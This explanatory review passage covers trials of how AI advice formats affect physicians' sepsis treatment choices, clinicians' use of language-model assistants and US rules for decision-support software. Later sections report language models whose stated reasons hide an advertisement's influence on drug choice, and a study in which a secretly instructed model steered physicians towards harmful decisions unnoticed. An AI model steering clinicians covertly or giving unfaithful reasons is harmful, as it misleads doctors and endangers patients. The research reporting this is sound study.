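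Five critical care specialists, with 15 to 22 years of experience, scored every possible plan for every patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's advice. When their scores for a plan differed by more than three points, they discussed it and agreed on a score. This happened for 28 of the 88 plans. A physician's choice was "optimal" if the plan had the highest score for that patient. Each patient had one to four such plans.

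The panel's scores come much closer to measuring decision quality than agreement with the software does, but they are still opinions. In at least one case, the best plan scored only 5. Under the optimal measure, a plan just below the top score counts as no better than a dangerous one.

### What the trial found

| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
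|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers estimated the last column by keeping only the unaided physicians' choices that the advice allowed. When the advice listed options to avoid, for example, they kept every choice that wasn't on the list.

Only one difference between formats was statistically significant. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid:

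| Comparison | Odds ratio for an optimal choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment against options to avoid | 2.08 | 0.002 |
| Recommended treatment against options to consider | 1.56 | 0.14 |
| Recommended treatment against no AI | 1.69 | 0.077 |
| Options to consider against no AI | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Options to avoid against no AI | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The trial therefore doesn't show that a single recommendation is better than a list of options to consider, or that any of the formats is better than no AI. It also doesn't show that they are equally good. The researchers planned for enough physicians to detect an odds ratio of about 1.8, so they could easily have missed a true odds ratio of 1.56. The 95% confidence interval for that comparison, 1.04 to 2.34, excludes 1, but unlike the p-value, it apparently isn't adjusted for the number of comparisons.

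The results vary slightly with how the data are analysed. The researchers had registered a plan to compare the full seven-point scores, but made the share of optimal choices their main result because it was easier to interpret. In the registered analysis, the difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049). In another analysis, which counted "good enough" choices and adjusted for the quality of the AI's advice, the single recommendation beat both options to consider (p = 0.042) and no AI (p = 0.008). This is a reason to run a larger trial, but it would be a mistake to treat the most favourable of several analyses as the result.

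Unaided, the physicians chose an optimal plan less than half the time, even though 78% of participants rated themselves experts in treating sepsis and 92% had worked in intensive care for more than five years. As a group, they picked an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient. This much disagreement leaves plenty of room for software to help, although some of it may reflect equipoise rather than mistakes.

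### Advice adaptation

Always following the single recommendation would have led to optimal choices only 31.8% of the time, which implies that it was optimal for just two of the six patients. The physicians who saw it did far better. Their choices show that it influenced them, which counts against the explanation that they ignored it when it was wrong.

The researchers placed all the plans on a grid, with fluid decisions on one axis and vasopressor decisions on the other. They checked whether physicians chose a plan the AI mentioned, a neighbouring plan, or one further away. A neighbouring plan matches a mentioned plan on one decision and is one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommends one vasopressor and no fluid, a neighbouring plan is one vasopressor and up to a litre of fluid.

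| Format and quality of advice | Chose a neighbouring plan without AI | Chose a neighbouring plan with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment, good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Recommended treatment, poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |
| Options to consider, good advice | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Options to consider, poor advice | 42.1% | 38.2% |

When the single recommendation was poor, more physicians chose a plan next to it, and those plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". A doctor sees a recommendation that doesn't fit her assessment, reconsiders the patient, and moves towards the advice without accepting all of it. One patient, Margaret Kim, was a 63-year-old with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. The share of physicians who planned to add a vasopressor only if fluid failed was 24 percentage points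 higher with the recommendation than without AI. The AI couldn't have recommended that plan, because its twelve options didn't include conditional ones.

Physicians used neighbouring plans more often after poor advice, but that increase alone could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The change in their use of these plans differed significantly between poor and good advice, which is firmer evidence. The researchers conclude that physicians adapted the advice selectively, according to its quality.

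A simple pull towards the recommendation could produce the same pattern, even if physicians couldn't tell whether the advice was good. When the recommendation was right, physicians who would otherwise have chosen a neighbouring plan would need to move only one step to reach it. When it was wrong, others who would have chosen a more distant plan would move part of the way towards it. The single recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly the plan it named from 8.0% to 26.8%, and that increase did not depend significantly on whether the plan was optimal. This closely resembles the anchoring that researchers measured in pathologists and intensive-care doctors, except that here it may have helped.

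It could help only because the poor recommendations were close to the best plans. The odds that a choice was optimal were about 48 times as high for neighbouring plans as for more distant ones, so in these four cases the best plans were mostly one step from the AI's. If a recommendation is two steps from the best plan, moving one step towards that plan won't reach it, and a doctor who started with the right plan might abandon it. Six patients are too few to show how often a weak model's recommendation is only one step off.

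### Why the lists helped less

Showing physicians a list of options to consider raised the share who chose a listed plan from 15.6% to 38.5%. This 23-point increase is only slightly larger than the 19-point increase with a single recommendation, and a list of two or three plans will match more physicians' choices than a single plan will. The clearest evidence of uncritical use comes from the three cases in which the list was poor. For those patients, only 1.8% of unaided physicians chose a listed plan, compared with 17.8% of those who saw the list. There was no matching shift towards neighbouring plans, which would have been better than more distant ones.

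The researchers suggest that a list takes more effort to understand, which leaves less attention for the patient. A single recommendation is quick to read, so a doctor who disagrees with it can go straight back to the case. The physicians' reports partly support this. Those who saw the single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. Five of the seven who wrote that it had prompted them to rethink the case were in that group. Several physicians who were shown options to consider complained that the suggestions contradicted each other.

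But there were few of these comments, and physicians rated the three formats about equally easy to use. There are other possible explanations. A doctor who thinks a single recommended plan is wrong has to work out a better one, whereas a doctor given a list may find one of its plans tolerable. If two listed plans point in opposite directions, the doctor also has no obvious direction in which to adapt them. Finally, three plans have many neighbours on a small grid, so unaided physicians often chose a neighbouring plan anyway, which left less room for an increase.

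Listing options to avoid mostly had little effect because physicians rarely wanted those treatments. In three of the six cases, however, the AI warned against a high-quality plan, and the share of physicians choosing a plan on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Such warnings can therefore lead doctors to reject the right treatment. Twenty-three physicians in this group also commented that knowing what to do would be more helpful than knowing what not to do.

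These results are more consistent with Altinger and colleagues' prescribing trial than they first appear. In both trials, suggesting several alternatives changed what many doctors chose, but only the sepsis trial measured whether they chose well.

### Did the lists include ranks or reasons?

The trial paper describes options to consider as two or three treatments with lower mortality risk than other viable options. It does not describe a ranking of them, a numerical risk for each, or reasons to choose one over another. Physicians' comments suggest that they wanted this information. One wrote that it was frustrating to get "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and four of the five who asked for more precise numerical predictions had seen this format.

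The format was therefore closer to an unranked list than to ranked or tiered options with reasons. A tiered list would also show the preferred and discouraged treatments on the same screen, but the trial showed them to different physicians. The trial's results are evidence against giving physicians a few conflicting suggestions and leaving them to work out the differences, but only indirect evidence about a well-explained ranking.

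Ranking the options might have changed the result in an unexpected way. The top option would have been the same plan that the other group saw as its single recommendation, and physicians who saw only that plan did at least as well as those who saw the whole list. Anchoring on the first item, which critics of ranked lists worry about, might therefore have done no harm in this trial. However, numbering the plans would have given weight to differences in death rates that might be due to one or two patients.

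Adding good reasons would have been harder. The model's output could show that similar patients died less often with one plan, but not why that plan suited this patient better. Across all three formats, 23 physicians wanted a causal explanation of the advice and 13 wanted references to published research.

### An earlier test of a ranked chart

Some of the same researchers had already tried something closer to ranked options. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician, the program that suggests doses for sepsis, and noticed that it often gave several doses similar values. So they designed a chart that ranked five treatments by the AI's score and coloured each bar to show how often doctors had given that treatment to similar patients.

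Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each decided four cases while thinking aloud. They had no AI for the first, a text recommendation for the second, the recommendation plus the main facts behind it for the third, and the recommendation plus the ranked chart for the last. The researchers picked cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

Clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendation about 42% of the time in all three AI formats, including the chart. Without AI, 33% of their decisions matched it anyway, so the AI had little effect on agreement. Clinicians rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale with the chart than with no AI. The chart always came last, so tiredness might have contributed, but several clinicians said they spent more effort when an explanation didn't match their own view of the patient.

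That extra effort could be a good sign if doctors are considering more possibilities. One clinician chose to give fluid instead of restarting a vasopressor because the chart showed that few doctors had restarted one. Another praised the chance to compare the outcomes of different decisions. A third accepted the highest-scoring treatment because the score seemed to mean that patients had done better, but the records were confounded, so the treatment may not have been the reason. Some clinicians also worried that showing what other doctors do would teach beginners common mistakes.

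In the think-aloud recordings, half of the clinicians accepted some parts of the AI's advice and rejected others, an early form of advice adaptation that Sivaraman and colleagues called "negotiation". For example, they might agree to a vasopressor but also give fluid, or first wait a few hours to see whether fluid worked. Seven of the others ignored the advice completely. A study that recorded only whether clinicians followed the AI would have grouped many of the negotiators with those who ignored it.

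The study couldn't show whether the ranked chart improved decisions, because nobody knew the right treatments and each format had only 24 decisions. Clinicians agreed with the choice that a majority of senior doctors had made unaided 50% of the time with AI, compared with 63% without it. The AI might have made their decisions worse, or just less conventional.

### Which information helped doctors compare plans

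*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* studied the individual pieces of information on such screens. The researchers first joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 critical care fellows (doctors in the last stage of specialist training) to think aloud through four complex cases. The fellows saw different combinations of risk estimates, unusual facts about the patient, other doctors' actions and suggested plans.

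Fellows were more likely to consider a treatment when their screens mentioned it. Richard Sullivan, the man with heart failure who had received three litres of fluid, might have benefited from a diuretic. Of the 19 fellows whose screens mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving one and nine did. Of the six fellows without AI, one considered it. With so few fellows, the difference could be due to chance, but it shows how a list might prevent an omission. A list could also spread a bad idea, since the mention had this effect whatever else the screen showed about the treatment.

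Seeing plans compared helped fellows choose between them. One fellow was deciding whether to give Richard a diuretic or do nothing, and chose the diuretic after seeing that it had the better predicted outcome. When the predictions showed no meaningful difference, some fellows felt reassured that they could use their normal approach. One said, "It sounds like you could have done anything here."

The fellows also wanted the AI to evaluate the plans they were already considering. Several were frustrated by options that seemed irrelevant or unsafe, and just as frustrated when the system had too little data on a plan they favoured. A fixed list of two or three treatments is likely to cause both problems. An interactive list could let the doctor enter her plan and compare it with the alternatives, as two of the prototypes did.

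Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of this improved decisions. But fellows compared treatments using each plan's risks and records of other doctors' choices, and the later trial's description of options to consider includes neither. Researchers could test whether this information matters by repeating the trial with a plain list, the same list with risks, and the same list with both risks and reasons.

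### How far the trial's results apply

The trial tested a weak model on hard cases. If the single recommendation had been optimal for five of the six patients, physicians could have beaten their unaided score by following it, and adapting it would often have made their choices worse. One could then object that the extra options in a list distract from a correct answer. For a straightforward patient, the format might barely matter, because doctors can already follow guidelines.

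The formats might also work differently at the bedside. Physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each written case, and they couldn't examine the patient or see how she responded to a small amount of fluid. In the 2023 study, 11 of the 24 clinicians mentioned checks they would normally make next, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see how her circulation responds. Doctors who can test a suggestion may be less likely to accept a poor one from a list, though being busy and often interrupted might make them more likely to accept it.

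The physicians in the trial were also unusually experienced, and more than three-quarters worked in university-affiliated hospitals. Less experienced doctors might not know how to improve on a poor recommendation.

### Showing one answer first

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest progressive disclosure, in which the screen first shows the single recommendation and the doctor can then open further options. This would keep the simplicity that may have helped physicians rethink their plans.

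The trial did not test this design, and doctors might rarely open the second screen, just as junior doctors rarely opened Isabel. Doctors who are confident in a wrong recommendation have the least reason to look further. Hiding the alternatives seems better suited to deciding the next four hours of fluid treatment than to a choice like antibiotics for cystitis, where the doctor should discuss reasonable options with the patient.

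The researchers also propose flagging complex cases and displaying advice differently for them. The software could do this automatically, since it can already detect when a patient has many abnormal results or when the plausible plans differ widely. A flag might help even specialists, because many of the fellows in the reasoning-cues study treated cases chosen for their complexity as straightforward.

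## Language-model assistants and the choice between defensible treatments

In the sepsis trial, researchers decided which format each physician saw. Doctors who use a language-model assistant, a program that writes an answer to whatever they type, largely choose the format themselves by how they word their requests. The assistant may name one drug if a doctor types "What should I prescribe for her?", but it will probably give something like a tiered list if the doctor asks for every first-line treatment with reasons.

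### What doctors ask

The largest study of this kind of use covers OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians that draws on medical journals. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), about 950,000 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used it between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. Yesil (2026), in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*, gives more figures from the same study, which appeared in *JAMA*:

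| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions sent | 271 million |
| Average questions per user per month | 39.5, up from 18.0 |
| Questions about treatment and management | 33.1% |
| Questions about diagnosis | 13.9% |
| Physicians' questions outside their own specialty | 35% for oncologists, up to 88% for emergency physicians |

On these averages, a user asks roughly 13 treatment questions a month. Yet most published evaluations test such tools on diagnosis or exam questions, as *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, points out.

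A doctor working outside her specialty is less likely to spot a bad recommendation or notice a missing option. The 88% figure probably overstates this problem, because emergency physicians see every kind of illness, yet a question about a bladder infection may count as outside their specialty.

The study measured how much clinicians used the assistant, not whether its answers were right. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) notes that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence. But other figures also suggest that doctors ask about treatment more than diagnosis. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) cites the American Medical Association, which found that more than 80% of doctors use AI, 39% for standards of care and 17% for diagnosis.

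### Free text and fluent reasons

Watson's designers had it show every doctor green, yellow and red options. Language-model assistants usually have no fixed display, so one doctor can get a single drug and another a long table for the same patient, depending on how they ask. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the wording of the question and the order of the clinical facts also changed the advice itself.

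Rahdari and colleagues observed 12 clinicians working through complex written cases with an assistant. The clinicians gave it detailed patient information but skimmed its answer for one fact that confirmed what they already thought. A doctor who reads this way can take away a single answer even from a careful list. The clinicians engaged more deeply when they had to write the model a formal note, as if to a specialist, and when a visual display let them compare its reasoning at a glance. They disliked probabilities and nested screens, which counts against designs that hide the alternatives behind a click.

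Assistants also readily give reasons, usually in good prose. But a language model produces its reasons in much the same way as its recommendation, by generating likely text, so the reasons may not reflect how it reached the recommendation. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the process that led to the output.

A language model's explanation of its treatment choice can leave out something that influenced the choice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Without an advertisement, the models chose a particular drug in 35% of answers. When the researchers added a clearly labelled advertisement for that drug, the share rose to 47.6%, a change in roughly one answer in eight. *Реклама лекарства перед вопросом сдвигала выбор препарата у 12 чат-ботов* (Khusainov, 2026) adds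 that the answers looked reasonable and that only about a third of them mentioned the advertisement. A doctor reading one of the others could not have detected its influence by checking the stated reasons.

OpenEvidence is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). However, the experiment put the advertisement into the text that the models processed, and an advertisement that only appears beside an answer does not necessarily affect that answer.

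Reasons can persuade even when they are wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Wrong advice for doctors trained in AI

One remedy is to teach doctors how these models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) describes a test of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult the AI's advice or ignore it. The advice was accurate throughout for half of the physicians, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

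Across all six cases, physicians with accurate advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, unadjusted scores on those cases were about 23 points lower with flawed advice.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that got worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited as support the results of an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity.

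The advice in this case was therefore close to a single answer with a rationale. The rationale contained a mistake that a physician could catch without expertise in nerve diseases, because the case included no electromyogram. The average scores don't show how many physicians noticed the mistake.

As Bihorac points out, everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. No group worked without AI, so the trial also can't show whether flawed AI advice was worse than none. The trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but doctors may stop checking for mistakes if they rarely see any.

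This effect can occur without fluent prose. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

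### Comparing the doctor's opinion with the model's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a different format in a trial later published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases, either with conventional resources or with a customised version of GPT. In the AI workflows, the clinician and the model each assessed the case. The model then wrote a synthesis listing where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Some clinicians saw the model's assessment before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

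| Workflow | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician's assessment first | 82% |
| Model's assessment first | 85% |
| Model alone | 90% |

Both AI workflows clearly outperformed conventional resources, but the difference between the two workflows could be due to chance. The lack of a clear difference need not conflict with the experiments on cognitive forcing, because forcing helps mainly when the advice is wrong, and this model was usually right.

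The synthesis evaluates the doctor's own idea alongside the model's, as the critical care fellows in the sepsis research wanted. Everett and colleagues showed that clinicians did better with this format when the model was good. They did not compare it with a bare answer from the same model, or plant errors as Qazi and colleagues did. A trial that did both could show whether a list of disagreements helps doctors catch mistakes.

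Both of these trials concerned diagnosis. The best-known trial on treatment is by Goh and colleagues. It used questions with no textbook answer, such as how long before surgery a patient should stop taking blood thinners (Stanford University, 2025). As Rahdari and colleagues summarise it, 92 physicians took part, and experts gave higher marks to those who could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources than to those with conventional resources alone. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it.

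Goh's trial shows that an assistant can improve treatment decisions. The physicians in the trial typed their own questions, so the assistant's advice had no set format, and the trial doesn't show whether one recommendation or several would have improved decisions more.

### When both treatments are defensible

Experts can mark a dangerous recommendation as wrong, but an assistant's influence is harder to detect when every option is acceptable. Redacción Médica's *¿Cuánto te fías de tu Claude?* (2026) warns that a model can steer doctors towards reasonable but debatable decisions, which they then believe are their own.

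Suppose that 60 out of 100 doctors would choose treatment A unaided, 40 would choose B, and both treatments are acceptable. If an assistant always recommends A, and 30% of the doctors who prefer B follow it, the share choosing A rises to 72%. No patient gets a wrong treatment, so a study that counted errors would find no effect. Researchers could measure the influence by randomly giving doctors an assistant that recommends A or one that recommends B:

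steering = share choosing A when the assistant recommends A − share choosing A when it recommends B

If the second assistant is equally persuasive, it reduces the share choosing A to 42%, and the steering is 30 percentage points. The researchers could then show both treatments and their trade-offs to see whether the steering shrinks. It might not, since short lists in the sepsis trial swayed physicians about as much as a single recommendation did.

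Doctors may not notice that an assistant is steering them. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed a model to steer physicians towards harmful decisions, and most of the physicians who made such decisions reported nothing unusual (*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*). An assistant's preference between two acceptable treatments should be even harder to notice, because no bad outcome or broken rule would alert the doctor.

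A model can have such a preference without being instructed to. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* tested language models on medical ethics dilemmas that divide reasonable physicians, such as conflicts between a patient's wishes and welfare. As a group, the models varied about as much as physicians do, but each model's decisions were nearly deterministic, even though it discussed the competing values first.

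An assistant's answers can therefore read as balanced even though they almost always reach the same conclusion. A doctor who asks the same assistant again is not getting an independent second opinion. If hundreds of thousands of clinicians rely on one assistant, its priorities could also gradually replace the variety in how they resolve close decisions. Some of that variety is arbitrary, and patients would lose nothing without it, but some reflects what different patients want.

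These were ethical dilemmas, so models may behave differently when choosing between two antibiotics. But many treatment choices contain a small dilemma of the same kind. For the woman with cystitis, the dilemma is whether avoiding antibiotics is worth the extra discomfort and risk. If the assistant resolves that trade-off before answering, her doctor may never raise it with her.

### Whether the list is complete

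Asking the assistant for all the options helps only if it lists them all. Unlike NCCN's panels or a set-valued algorithm, a chat assistant may generate a new list for each question. The list looks complete even if an appropriate treatment is missing.

For example, an assistant might list nitrofurantoin, fosfomycin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman with cystitis. The list would include only two of the European guideline's four first-line drugs and leave out treatment without antibiotics. Nothing in it is obviously wrong, so the doctor would already need to know the guideline to see the problem.

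A drug's fame may affect whether an assistant recommends it. Redacción Médica's *¿Qué tal se le da a la IA recomendar fármacos?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of five models that recommended drugs rather badly and relied too much on how prominent a drug was online. Such a model would be more likely to omit a lesser-known drug, such as nitroxoline, than a famous one.

The evidence on ranking is mixed. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, described by Penn LDI, found that models gave inconsistent recommendations in difficult hospital cases. But in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the models' priorities for preventive care largely matched physicians', with an average correlation of 0.83. Under time pressure, models and physicians both focused on the most valuable services but became less consistent.

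Two rankings can have a correlation that high and still disagree about which item comes first. For example, two lists of five items that differ only in the order of the top two have a Spearman correlation of 0.9. If doctors mostly take the top item, agreement on the rest of the order does little for them.

### Strategies that depend on conditions

An assistant's developers can also fix the structure of the answer in advance, as in older CDS. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE), which produces a "conditional strategy" listing the reasonable treatments, the conditions that must be met before each can go ahead, and what to do if they aren't met.

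One case was a 68-year-old whose lung cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. The patient also had interstitial lung disease, which inflames or scars the lungs, needed oxygen continuously and could do little unaided. Radiotherapy might control the cancer locally, but it could also damage the lungs permanently. MCE ranked conservative local radiotherapy first, kept more intensive treatment as a conditional option, and named gentle palliative radiotherapy or supportive care as the fallback. It also listed tests to confirm the recurrence, look for spread and check what the lungs could tolerate, and tied the next step to their results:

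| Result of the checks | Next step |
|---|---|
| They support the key assumptions | Keep or advance local treatment |
| They contradict a key assumption | Switch to gentler palliative or supportive care |
| They leave it uncertain | Stay with the conservative plan, delay anything stronger, and reassess |

A conditional strategy shows the doctor which missing fact would change the order of the treatments. An ordinary tiered list, which labels treatments "preferred" or "acceptable" as things stand, doesn't include this. The strategy also gives her something concrete to check, which the explanations in many earlier experiments did not.

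To evaluate MCE, 20 senior physicians from six disciplines wrote six reference requirements for each of 40 real cases. They accepted 139 of the 240 requirements outright and 101 only under certain conditions. Then 250 physicians from 98 institutions wrote strategies for nine cases each: three unaided, three with reference material that the software had retrieved from the knowledge base MCE used, and three with MCE. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how fully a strategy met the requirements.

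| Support | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.40 |
| Retrieved reference material | 61.05 |
| MCE | 66.27 |

Physicians with MCE scored 12.87 points higher than unaided physicians (95% CI 11.18 to 14.55) and 5.22 points higher than physicians with the reference material (3.52 to 6.93). So about 60% of the improvement came with good reference material alone, and the rest with MCE's organised strategy. The largest gain over unaided physicians, 20.64 points, was in the part of the score that covers treatment options and their conditions, which suggests that doctors, like assistants, leave out options when nothing prompts them.

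Thorough answers score higher, which makes the score a limited measure of decision quality. A physician could raise her score by copying MCE's alternatives and conditions into her plan, even if her choice of treatment stayed the same or got worse. The scores correlated fairly well (0.671) with physicians' judgements of whether whole strategies were acceptable, so they measure something clinically relevant. But none of the physicians were shown just one recommendation from MCE, and the comparison did not test what happens when MCE is wrong. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company.

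MCE's own answers, in the same format, were shorter than those of the average physician who used it but scored 19.11 points higher. The score doesn't show whether the physicians had good reasons for leaving out some of MCE's points or skimmed its answers, as Rahdari's clinicians did.

### The cost of thorough plans

A more complete answer can also cost more. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes an *NEJM AI* study in which researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models the notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits. Each model proposed a care plan, and the researchers priced both that plan and the physician's at 2026 Medicare rates.

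| | Physicians | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests, per visit | $71 | $176 |
| Everything else, per visit | $26 | $138 |
| Total, per visit | $97 | $314 |

Individual models averaged between $209 and $599. Tests account for just under half of the extra $217. The models also recommended prescriptions and specialist referrals two to five times as often as the physicians did. In the 66.5% of cases where physicians had ordered no tests, the models added them 45% to 79% of the time, often as routine blood panels.

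Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something useful that the physician had left out. The physicians had seen the patients, while the models had only the notes, so some of the additional tests may have been reasonable precautions in the absence of an examination. The researchers compare the plans to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

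The study doesn't show that ranked options are expensive. A doctor chooses one antibiotic from a tiered list but may order everything in a care plan. Alternatives and additional steps are easy to confuse when an assistant mixes them, so designers should separate "choose one of these" from "also consider these".

Instructing the models to be careful with money reduced the excess cost but didn't eliminate it. A hospital or insurer might therefore prefer to restrict the output to one inexpensive plan, much as oncology pathways do. That would save money on unnecessary tests but could also exclude treatments that suit particular patients better.

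### From advice to prepared orders

Some software now goes beyond advice and prepares the order for the doctor to approve. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for clinical software. Applied to the woman with cystitis, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the guideline on cystitis |
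| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends nitrofurantoin, or shows a tiered list |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in a nitrofurantoin prescription for the doctor to approve |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the prescription itself if she meets criteria that the clinic has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follows her progress and changes treatment when it judges this necessary |

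Each level applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, so the same program could be at A1 for antibiotics and A2 for blood tests. Liu and Liu draw two important boundaries between levels. At A2, the software starts preparing orders that a hospital's systems can carry out, and at A3, it no longer needs a person's approval for each case.

Moving from A1 to A2 favors a single answer, because an order has to specify one drug, one dose and one duration. Even if the software starts with a tiered list, it has to pick one treatment to fill in the order. The doctor can then approve that treatment with one click, but choosing another means editing or rewriting the order. The software's pick is therefore a default, and in the experiment with order sets, residents who started with preselected orders ordered more unnecessary items. If the software preselected everything in an expensive care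 plan, doctors might approve many tests that they would not have ordered themselves.

Liu and Liu say that approval at A2 should be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor's approval hardly seems informed if she doesn't know the alternatives. The assistant could prepare an order for each preferred treatment and preselect none, so that she would still need only one click but would have to choose. This seems practical for four antibiotics but could become unwieldy with a dozen regimens.

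At A3, the doctor sees neither a list nor a single answer before the software acts. A tiered list could still limit what the software may do, for example by letting it prescribe only from the preferred tier and making it send every other case to a doctor. But someone would have to discuss the options with the patient before the software prescribed. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level, which seems especially likely when the choice depends on the patient's preferences.

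## The US device rule on single recommendations

In the United States, software that recommends treatments may count as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a device's maker to get clearance or approval before selling it. Software that isn't legally a device needs neither. Whether a program counts as a device depends partly on how many treatments it shows, so developers have both legal and clinical reasons to consider the format.

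### The four criteria

Congress set four criteria for non-device clinical decision support (CDS) software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Software must meet all four to qualify. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

| Criterion | What the Act requires | A program for the woman with cystitis |
|---|---|---|
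| 1 | The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Reads the lab's report, not the image of the sample |
| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses her symptoms, her kidney function and a guideline |
| 3 | It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Suggests antibiotics to her doctor, not to her |
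| 4 | It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them | Shows which guideline it used and which facts mattered |

A program that analyzes a scan and returns a prioritized list of diagnoses fails the first criterion, which is enough to make it a device, however good the list and its reasons are.

For treatment advice, most of the argument is about the third and fourth criteria. The third doesn't state how many recommendations a program must give. The fourth depends on whether the developer intends the software to let doctors check the basis of its advice, not on whether doctors do check it.

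The government can bring a type of exempt software back under device regulation, after notice and public comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The industry's guidelines of 2017

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, wrote voluntary guidelines with its own reading of the Act before the FDA had explained its interpretation. The coalition included software developers, clinical societies, insurers and patient groups. It released the final version on 30 August 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDS Coalition lays out 3 standards for clinical decision support developers*.

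The guidelines covered "medium-risk" software. As Miliard, in *Coalition publishes CDS software design guidelines*, explains, this meant software that analyses a patient's information and produces a particular recommendation, "with or without additional recommendations". The coalition therefore put single answers and lists in the same category. Healthcare Dive lists the three questions that it wanted developers to ask:

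1. Can the user understand and assess the clinical basis of the recommendation?
2. Could the user make the decision competently without the software?
3. Will the user have enough time to think about the recommendation before deciding?

Machine learning made the first question hard to answer, because the software often can't explain its conclusions. Health Data Management's *Industry group issues its clinical decision support guidelines* describes the coalition's workaround. If part of a recommendation comes from a simple rule, such as an allergy check, the software should show the rule. For the rest, it should disclose that the advice comes from machine learning, how often the system has been right, and what data it learned from. It should also describe the association it found as precisely as possible and give its level of confidence.

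The coalition's leader, the medical device lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson, defended self-regulation in *Why New Guidelines Are the Best Way to Address Medium-Risk CDS Software* (2017). He pointed out that power tools cause about 125,000 injuries a year in the United States, yet nobody needs government approval to sell a new one. He thought the government should require advance approval only for products that can do serious, irreversible harm and whose users can't protect themselves with ordinary diligence. He argued that doctors who can see the software's logic and the patient data can protect their patients.

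That last step is the weak one, because faulty alerts led the medical students in the prescribing experiment to make far more errors, despite a warning and a drug reference at hand. Thompson was also open about the industry's interest in the outcome. Fierce Healthcare's *Industry coalition finalizes clinical decision support guidelines aimed at self-regulation* quotes him arguing that if companies avoided injuring patients, the FDA would be less likely to expand its regulation.

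### The 2022 guidance

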